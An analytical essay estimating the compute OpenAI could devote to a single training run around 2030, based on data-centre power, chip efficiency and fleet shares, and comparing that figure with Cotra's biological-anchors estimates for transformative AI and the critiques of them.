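If efficiency keeps improving by 26 to 40 percent a year after 2028, chips installed at the end of 2030 will provide 4.6 to 5.7 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power. In 100 days, a gigawatt of these chips would perform 2.4 to 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Most of OpenAI's capacity won't have chips that new. A site usually keeps its original chips for several years, so OpenAI's fleet in 2030 will range from 2025 Blackwells to Feynman's successors. For the middle case of 15 gigawatts, we assume that the 2.5 gigawatts already running perform like Abilene, the 8.6 from Stargate, Amazon and TensorWave like the two sites above, and the 3.5 in Ohio and Georgia like New Mexico with one more year of 40 percent improvement. On those assumptions, the fleet averages 2.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power, almost exactly the yield of the late-2028 sites.

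| Chips | H100-equivalents per GW of IT power | FLOP in 100 days per GW of IT power | FLOP in 100 days per GW of total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.8 million | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Blackwell, as at Abilene | 1.2 million | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Shackelford and New Mexico, late 2028 | 2.8 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| OpenAI's mixed fleet, end of 2030 | 2.8 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
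| Only new chips, end of 2030 | 4.6–5.7 million | 2.4–2.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.7–2.1 × 10²⁸ |

All the rows assume 8-bit training at 30 percent utilisation.

The mixed fleet could deliver more computation per gigawatt if the owners replaced old chips early. Berg and Ho write off the cost of chips over four years, which would make Abilene's Blackwells due for replacement around 2030. Installing the best 2030 chips across all 2.5 gigawatts running today would raise the fleet's average computation per gigawatt by about a quarter. Whether Oracle would do that depends on how much customers will still pay to rent the old chips.

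### How this compares with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The compute range is 30-fold, much wider than the 5-fold range in power, mostly because Epoch AI also varied the length of the run from two to nine months.

Its figure for a fixed 100 days, 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 5 gigawatts, is easier to compare. That is 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP per gigawatt of total power, about 30 percent more than the late-2028 result. The 2024 calculation starts from 1,700 watts per H100, including overhead, and assumes 8-bit training on chips four times as efficient. Its result implies a utilisation of about 34 percent. The whole gap arises because the late-2028 sites are only about 3.6 times as efficient as H100s and the calculation above uses 30 percent utilisation.

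The age of the chips matters more at the top of the range. Five gigawatts of the mixed 2030 fleet would deliver about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months, half of Epoch AI's upper figure. A campus with only new chips could reach 2.8 × 10²⁹. The 2024 range is therefore still sound for a campus that opens in 2030, but its upper end is too high for one that opens in 2028 and keeps its original chips.

Berg and Ho's estimate is more optimistic. They expected 27 million H100-equivalents to need 7.4 gigawatts by the end of 2027, or 3.6 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimates for actual sites are little more than half that, even a year later. Berg and Ho's figure is higher mostly because they expected more efficient chips, and partly because they add only 10 percent for cooling and losses.

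### Which inputs matter most

Number format has the largest effect. If training had to use 16-bit numbers, and later chips had the same ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed as Rubin, the mixed fleet would deliver about a quarter as much computation, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP per gigawatt of IT power. OpenAI is unlikely to train this way, but the case matters when comparing the result with a requirement from 2020.

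With 8-bit training, utilisation is the main uncertainty. The yield is 1.0 × 10²⁸ at 20 percent utilisation and 1.9 × 10²⁸ at 40 percent. The estimate of H100-equivalents per gigawatt could also be off by perhaps a third in either direction, given the gap between Epoch AI's projections and Nvidia's announced figures. If both errors went the same way, the yield could be as low as 0.7 × 10²⁸ or as high as 2.6 × 10²⁸.

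In the middle case, the efficiency of chips released after 2028 matters little, because they would go into only about a quarter of the capacity. If their efficiency improved by 26 percent a year instead of 40, the fleet's average computation per gigawatt would fall by less than 5 percent. The effect would be much larger if OpenAI came close to its aim of 30 gigawatts, because nearly all of the extra capacity would open in 2029 or 2030.

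## How large a training run could OpenAI do around 2030?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In 2025 xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to take less training compute than the one before it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until about September 2024, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, usually took a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Researchers then learned to train models to reason at length, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could match a model's performance with about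 a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI applied them to a model smaller than GPT-4.5 because competitors were catching up and it lacked the time, data and experiment compute to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pretraining.

It was probably right. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP stops in 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the closed models of 2026. But OpenAI has disclosed enough about GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, for a rough calculation. Aidan Clark, its vice president of research, said OpenAI pretrained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies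 them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts it at 90 to 120 days but gives no source.

Each of these chips peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 1.2 to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 to 120 days, roughly three times Grok 4's total. If OpenAI trained in 16 bits, the figure would be half that. Estimates of this kind are uncertain even for models that outsiders have studied carefully. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, but its separate estimate of the hardware (40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days) implies a total closer to 2 × 10²⁶.

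If the estimate for Astra is about right, OpenAI moved faster than Epoch AI's Josh You expected. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he predicted that no new pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. The next run may be much larger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of 400,000 chips for OpenAI's next model, which Infobae calculates would need about 1.2 gigawatts, the full capacity of the Abilene site. In 100 days, the chips would do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

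### How much of the fleet one run can use

OpenAI spends most of its research compute on experiments, generating training data, and other research rather than on the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the research money paid for final training runs of released models. The totals come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter of the year.

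The same pattern holds at two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their compute spending when they went public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took about 12 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, compared with just under 10 percent at OpenAI. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably larger than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

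These figures seem to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that AI power is split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. Part of the explanation is that final training runs don't last all year. A run that uses a third of the chips for a third of the year takes only a ninth of the year's chip time. The size of a single run depends on how many chips a company can set aside while the run lasts.

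OpenAI set aside a large share of its chips for GPT-4.5. Its fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so it probably had around 200,000 in mid-2024. GPT-4.5's 40,000 to 100,000 chips would have been between a fifth and a half of that fleet. Astra's share was smaller, because its 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s, a seventh of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the fleet has grown since then.

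OpenAI would find it hard to justify giving half its chips to one training run. You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would have tied up about half of the company's chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible" when it needed them for users and experiments. Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether scaling could continue allowed for a company devoting up to 80 percent of its capacity to training at the start of a large run, but neither GPT-4.5 nor Astra used close to that share. For planning, a third of the fleet looks like a reasonable upper figure and a seventh a reasonable lower one.

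Growing use of ChatGPT and other products would reduce the share. Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but Epoch AI reports that it took about half of the company's compute in 2025. If inference still takes half, a training run that uses a third of the fleet leaves only a sixth for experiments. OpenAI could accept that for a few months, but its researchers would have much less compute to develop the next model.

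Reinforcement learning complicates the division because most of the work resembles inference. The model has to generate attempts at each problem before it can be trained on them. OpenAI could generate these attempts across several buildings, on chips designed for inference or perhaps on chips that users leave idle at night. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning can therefore use more of the fleet than a pure pretraining run can.

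Reinforcement learning also gets fewer operations out of each chip, and Denain and Wu assume considerably lower utilisation for it than for pretraining. If half of a run's chip time went to reinforcement learning at a third of the usual utilisation, the run would do a third fewer FLOP than if it were all pretraining. Epoch AI also points out that a developer might use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total.

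### One campus or several

The simplest place for a training run is a single campus, where short, fast links connect all the chips. OpenAI's largest sites due in late 2028 are Shackelford County, with about 2 gigawatts of total power, and New Mexico, with 2.2 gigawatts. In 100 days at 30 percent utilisation, Shackelford County could do 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP and New Mexico could do 2.6 × 10²⁸. Other companies are building on a similar scale. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

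By the end of 2030, the campus in Pike County, Ohio, could be larger than either of OpenAI's two sites. If construction stays on schedule, it would have about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, enough for 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days with the newer chips it should contain. If construction runs a year late, it would have about 2.6 gigawatts, enough for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI might therefore not need to connect distant sites, but it would have to reserve the entire Ohio campus for training. If only the first 800 megawatts are ready by then, the limit for one campus stays at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

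A larger run would have to combine sites. OpenAI has some experience with this. GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any one OpenAI cluster could supply, so the company trained it on several, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. It is unclear how far apart those clusters were, which matters because the chips have to exchange results after every step.

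Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a design for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre connects them. Every site holds a complete copy of the model. The sites divide each batch of training text in proportion to their speed, and each calculates how its share should change the model. They then combine the results and make the same update to every copy before starting the next batch.

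This works only if the chips spend little time waiting for the network. Epoch AI considers a model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Extrapolating from published experiments, it estimates that batches larger than about 1.1 billion tokens would bring sharply diminishing returns. At that batch size, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, so finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each. If the exchange between sites takes less than a quarter of a second per update, it will lengthen the run by at most 5 percent.

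Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending the updates for 72 trillion parameters takes longer and requires a link of 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second between neighbouring sites, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. With such links, the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. The fibre and switches would cost roughly $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

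With Blackwell chips, the design gives 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. With a mix of chips like OpenAI's in 2030, the same 10 gigawatts would give about 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining for its example because it is the hardest kind of work to spread out. A real run with a lot of reinforcement learning would need less communication.

The design shows that distance isn't a hard limit, but there are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI's gigawatts will ever form one training system. OpenAI is contracting for most of that capacity to serve users and run experiments. The sites belong to different landlords and will contain different chips: Nvidia's in Ohio, AMD's at TensorWave, and OpenAI's own designs elsewhere. Sites with older Nvidia chips can take a smaller share of each batch, but getting chips from several makers to work on the same update would be much harder to engineer. A failure at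 one site could also hold up all the others.

OpenAI's choice of sites is also evidence about its plans. A single large campus can handle any training method, including one that needs far more communication than today's. If OpenAI had expected to need a 5-gigawatt pretraining run in 2028, it would have had reason to build one 5-gigawatt site instead of several smaller ones. The Ohio lease weakens this argument for 2030 and later, since it will eventually put 8 gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses and to link distant ones only when they can't get enough power at one site.

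### Why a longer run is not always better

OpenAI could also do a larger run on the same chips by training for longer. With a gigawatt of power, a year of training would provide more than three times as much computation as 100 days. But the finished model would have been trained with year-old methods and chips, and a competitor that started later might overtake it.

Suppose that better methods and newer chips together make a day of training four times as valuable each year, and that a company must commit to both when a run begins. To finish on a given date, it can start earlier and train for longer, or start later with better methods and chips. Starting a month earlier makes each day of training about 11 percent less valuable. Extending a run from two months to three is still worthwhile because it adds 50 percent more training, but extending it from nine months to ten adds only 11 percent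 and gains nothing. A run of L years is worth L × 4⁻ᴸ, which is greatest at L = 1/ln 4, or about 8.7 months. If progress were tenfold a year, the best length would be about five months.

Epoch AI puts the economic limit on the length of a training run at about nine months. Runs have been getting longer and would reach that limit around 2027 if the trend continued, with a 90 percent range from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

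In practice, runs will probably stay well under nine months. Companies want to release models often, and many runs already take more than 100 days. In a joint study, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power-industry research group, expect run length to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year through 2030. Starting from 100 days in 2026, that gives 146 to 207 days in 2030. A reasonable central assumption is 150 days, which allows 50 percent more computation than the 100 days assumed so far.

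### Longer lead times

Growth in the number of chips will be slower too. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer can rent less than $30 million of chips almost at once, while buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two or three years. For a $300 billion project, the chip industry would have to build new factories, which takes four or five years.

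These delays matter because investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for one ten times larger. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030 if it kept growing at its existing rate, but that longer lead times would push this back to around 2035. It acknowledged that the delay per tenfold increase might be only four months longer, not eight or twelve. Companies can also build quickly when they have to, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

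OpenAI's plans already include a slowdown of this kind. Its capacity tripled each year up to 2025, but it needs to grow by only about 51 percent a year to reach the middle case of 15 gigawatts in 2030. Reducing that figure further to allow for lead times would count the same delays twice.

OpenAI can grow its training runs faster than its fleet for a while by giving them a larger share of it. Raising the share from Astra's one-seventh to one-third would more than double the size of the run with no new chips, but OpenAI could only do this once. Epoch AI describes a similar limit for the industry. The leading developers may take a rising share of the world's AI compute for a few years, but after that their growth will depend on how fast the total grows.

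The timing of the run within 2030 matters less. A run that starts at the end of 2030 will produce a model in 2031, so a model finished in 2030 has to use the capacity available earlier. If every project is a year late, OpenAI will have about 12.4 gigawatts at the end of 2029, around 15 percent less than at the end of 2030.

### Whether there is enough to train on

Pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to compute the correction. Large models now usually use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design uses 4 trillion parameters per token, so training it on 2,000 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

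A run of 10²⁹ FLOP with the same balance between parameters and data as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth would need about 2,900 trillion tokens, far more than anyone has trained on. Behemoth, the largest model whose training details are public, used a little over 30 trillion. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by half by 2030. Much of that text is low quality.

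Epoch AI nevertheless thought that data would probably not prevent a run of this size. Counting images, video and repeated use of the same material, it estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for runs between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The range is wide because nobody knows how much a model can learn from video, or how much of the web is worth training on. AI-generated data could add to the supply.

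If the low figure is right, OpenAI could still do the run with a larger model. Training a model that uses 20 trillion parameters at a time on 400 trillion tokens would also take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But after training, it would need five times as much computation per token as the 4-trillion-parameter model, a serious drawback for a company with around a billion users. A shortage of data would therefore make a run of 10²⁹ FLOP less attractive, but not impossible.

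Reinforcement learning needs different material, namely problems and simulated tasks on which a computer can check the model's attempts. Developers can make more of these, but good ones take time to design, and Epoch AI lists them among the possible limits on training compute. Another limit that Epoch AI examined in 2024 is the delay from steps that have to happen one after another. This delay doesn't constrain training runs below 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is far more than OpenAI could attempt with 30 gigawatts.

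### The range for 2030

The table's figures are based on a mixed 2030 fleet, which would perform about 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP per gigawatt of total power in 100 days, or 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP per gigawatt of IT power. Where the table gives two figures for the 30-gigawatt aim, the lower one applies if OpenAI means total power and the higher one if it means IT power.

| Capacity used for the run | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in 150 days |
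|---|---|---|
| One campus of about 2 GW total power | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| A third of the middle case (5 GW of IT power) | 7 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| A third of 30 GW | 1.0–1.4 × 10²⁹ | 1.5–2.1 × 10²⁹ |
| All 30 GW | 3.0–4.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.5–6.3 × 10²⁹ |

The last row is a ceiling that OpenAI won't reach, because it would have to shut down ChatGPT and stop all its experiments during the run. The 30-gigawatt figures could be perhaps 30 percent higher if OpenAI reached its aim, since much of the extra capacity would have the newest chips. That would make little difference to the comparison, because the estimates for transformative AI span many orders of magnitude.

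Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. About 7 gigawatts of total power, a third of OpenAI's middle case, falls within that range, as does a third of 30 gigawatts. A single 2-gigawatt campus falls below it. The forecast is only a weak check on OpenAI's plans because it is for whichever company has the largest run and extends past trends without checking in detail whether anyone can supply the power.

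Astra's 100,000 chips drew about 0.3 gigawatts of total power. If the power of OpenAI's largest run grew by 2.2 times a year, the historical rate for the industry, it would reach 7 gigawatts in 2030. OpenAI's total capacity is growing more slowly, so the largest run's share of it would have to rise from a seventh or less to about a third. The share might rise that much if pretraining becomes worth the expense again, but OpenAI went the other way between GPT-4.5 and Astra.

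In 2024, Epoch AI estimated a higher figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 6 gigawatts, mostly because it assumed a longer run. Meta took 72 days to train Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch assumed that runs would be three times as long by 2030, or about seven months. For a run of that length, the yield used here gives 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A training run that used a quarter of 15 gigawatts for 150 days would do about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or roughly 10²⁹. That is nearly 60 times the estimate for Astra. The central range is 3 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the lower end, OpenAI would use a seventh of 15 gigawatts for 100 days, and at the upper end, it would have all 30 gigawatts and use a third of them for 150 days. A single 2-gigawatt campus could reach the lower end, but the upper end would almost certainly require OpenAI to connect several sites.

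## What do the biological anchors require?

Training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, depending on which comparison with biology one trusts. The middle of Cotra's distribution is a little under 10³⁵ FLOP, about a million times more than OpenAI could plausibly use in one training run around 2030.

Her report first estimates how many FLOP training a transformative model would take, and then when someone could afford them. She released it as a draft in 2020, warning in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had concentrated on the structure of the method. The dates are now outdated, but OpenAI's gigawatts have to be compared with the FLOP estimates, which are harder to check because nobody has yet trained a transformative model.

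### The speed of the brain

Most of the anchors depend on how fast the human brain computes. Cotra took her figure from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then her colleague at Open Philanthropy. His main method is to count signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, it needs roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the whole brain.

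Carlsmith compared this with three other methods. One takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales the computer's FLOP up to the whole brain. Another calculates a ceiling of nearly 10²² FLOP/s from the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The last starts from how much information neurons can send one another. He concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10 percent.

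An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so by Carlsmith's central figure a single chip already computes as fast as a brain. The anchors are so large because of the amount of training.

### From a brain to a training run

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight in Cotra's distribution, 30 percent. It starts from the size of the brain but takes the data requirement from experiments with neural networks. She multiplies three quantities:

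Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the work a model does that would take a person one second, such as reading about four words, however long the model takes. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, because the model designs of 2020 seemed less refined than the brain's.

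Cotra next estimates how many parameters such a model would have. A typical neural network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and the model would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep up with human speech and reactions, so each parameter would account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second. She uses about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

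Larger networks need more data. From the evidence available in 2020, she estimated that a network with N parameters needs about 1,700 × N^0.8 data points. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, this comes to 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

The remaining quantity is the length of each data point, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. It is roughly the subjective time needed to determine, during training, whether one version of a model is better than another. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, whereas a model learning to run a company might get it only after years. The medium-horizon anchor covers horizons from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds.

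Multiplying the central values gives 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of that, probably because she multiplied whole probability distributions, some of which are lopsided. A factor of seven matters little here. The central values imply training on about 650 billion years of subjective experience, compared with 400,000 years for AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft.

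This calculation magnifies any error in the brain estimate. A model ten times as large does ten times as many FLOP per second and needs about six times as many data points, so training it takes about 60 times as much computation. Carlsmith's main range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, so the range for training compute covers about seven.

### How long a horizon?

Cotra's other two neural-network anchors use the same formula with different horizons. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 second to 17 minutes and has a median compute estimate of 10³¹ FLOP. The long-horizon anchor extends to 32 years, with a median horizon of about a year and a median compute estimate of 10³⁸ FLOP. She gives them weights of 20 and 15 percent, respectively. Horizon length is her biggest source of uncertainty, and changing it alone moves the estimate by seven orders of magnitude.

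The case for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's, and thought they would more likely have to train a model until it became a good learner. Evolution produced animals that learn well in a similar way, and each round of selection took a generation, usually months or years.

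But there are several ways to shorten the horizon. People can judge straight away whether an action is likely to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long decision can be broken into short steps of reasoning, and a model might learn each step separately. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about 20, because quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

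Most training probably mixes horizons, and the average is very sensitive to the mix. In one of Cotra's examples, each tenfold longer timescale needs a fixed share of the training data left over from the shorter ones. The average horizon in that example is 15 minutes if short-horizon learning carries over well to longer tasks and 4.4 years if it carries over badly.

Developments since 2020 favour the shorter end, though not everyone agrees. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander rules out an anchor based on seconds because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative.

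Alexander seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. He uses measurements of how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon describes the feedback during training. Recent models did much of their learning by predicting the next word, so their success at tasks lasting hours suggests that short-horizon training carries over better than Cotra feared. But reinforcement learning on long problems lengthens the average training horizon, so this success is some evidence for horizons of minutes rather than years, though it doesn't prove that seconds are enough.

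### Genomes, lifetimes and evolution

The genome anchor changes only the number of parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, so Cotra assumes a model with about 750 million parameters that still does 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains rather than through all possible brains, and researchers might do the same. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

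She gave this anchor a weight of 10 percent, partly because nobody knew how to design such a compact model. She also tested the idea on a smaller problem. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so if genome size determined the cost, a little over $2 million would have been enough to train a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing speed to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as people do. Nobody had done so by 2020, which the neural-network formula would explain, since it puts the cost at about $200 million. She found the genome more convincing as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-horizon.

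The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, which gives a median of 10²⁷ FLOP. She did this because machines learn from far more experience than people do (GPT-3's training data amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading) and because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution.

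Cotra thought that figure was suspiciously low. AlphaStar had already used 10²³ FLOP at a cost of about $1 million, and rich companies could have paid for much larger runs if they had expected to get a transformative model. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10²⁸ and was one reason she gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

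The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. Cotra uses nematodes, tiny worms, as the typical ancestor. If 10²¹ of them were alive at any time and each did 10⁴ FLOP/s, together they did 10²⁵ FLOP every second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gives this anchor a weight of 10 percent.

Researchers could probably use less computation than evolution did. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft well with compute equal to a small fraction of one second of evolution by this count. Evolution also involved far larger populations than necessary and a very noisy measure of success. Cotra kept the anchor at 10⁴¹ anyway, partly to allow for computation she might have missed.

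She assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that the requirement is larger than any of the anchors suggests. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors have a combined weight of 35 percent, and the medium-horizon anchor has another 30, so the median of the whole distribution is close to the medium-horizon median. Accounting for overlap between the anchors raises it slightly, to just under 10³⁵ FLOP. An early reader who reviewed the *Draft report on AI timelines* rated the framework above every other way of forecasting AI but argued that the distribution should be substantially lower.

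### When could someone afford it?

To estimate when a training run could reach the required FLOP, Cotra forecast chip prices, spending and improvements in methods. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Better methods would halve the required FLOP every two to three years. Her model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

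Cotra's forecasts of hardware and spending have held up well so far. Together they imply that the largest training run of 2025 would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ used to train Grok 4. For 2030 they imply about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but OpenAI's plans would support a run roughly nine times as large. Cotra expected enormous data centres, but a little later.

Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was much too slow. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the training FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen about 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark directly but can't yet do the same for a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main input.

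Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the forecast came out too late mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast methods would improve. She assumed about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's later figures, which John Crox used in a 2025 review of Davidson's model, show about a threefold improvement each year. According to Alexander, methods for an easy task such as AlexNet's improve more slowly because researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the newer figures imply 10.7-fold growth. With that growth rate, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030.

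*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) had already pointed out that Cotra spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and much less on prices, methods and spending. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had entered chip prices and algorithmic progress as single values when they should have been ranges. Her model therefore looked more certain about the date than it should have.

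In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and gave it a 15 percent chance by 2030. Much of the change came from a lower target, because she now thought AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, rather than a virtual remote worker. Programming provides quick feedback and plenty of training data, which made short horizons more plausible. She also expected early AI products to attract more spending, and deep learning had continued to improve with scale.

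A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that none of the roughly five changes in Cotra's update was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So Alexander's account explains why the original dates were late, but not why Cotra changed her mind. She did so partly because she lowered her estimate of the compute required.

### Is biology the wrong place to start?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation the brain needs depends on its design, so a machine built differently could need far more or far less. Similarly, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

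Yudkowsky also thought new ideas would make the calculation irrelevant. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920, and a steady rate of algorithmic progress doesn't describe that kind of change well. If deep learning were going to take until the 2050s to produce powerful AI, researchers would have 30 years to find something better. He therefore expected powerful AI sooner than Cotra did, whether it came from deep learning or another method.

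In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly said she wasn't making. She didn't claim that developers would build transformative AI by copying the brain or by spending a particular number of FLOP, and her compute estimates were only one input to an overall forecast. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found but still valued the method for ruling out extremes.

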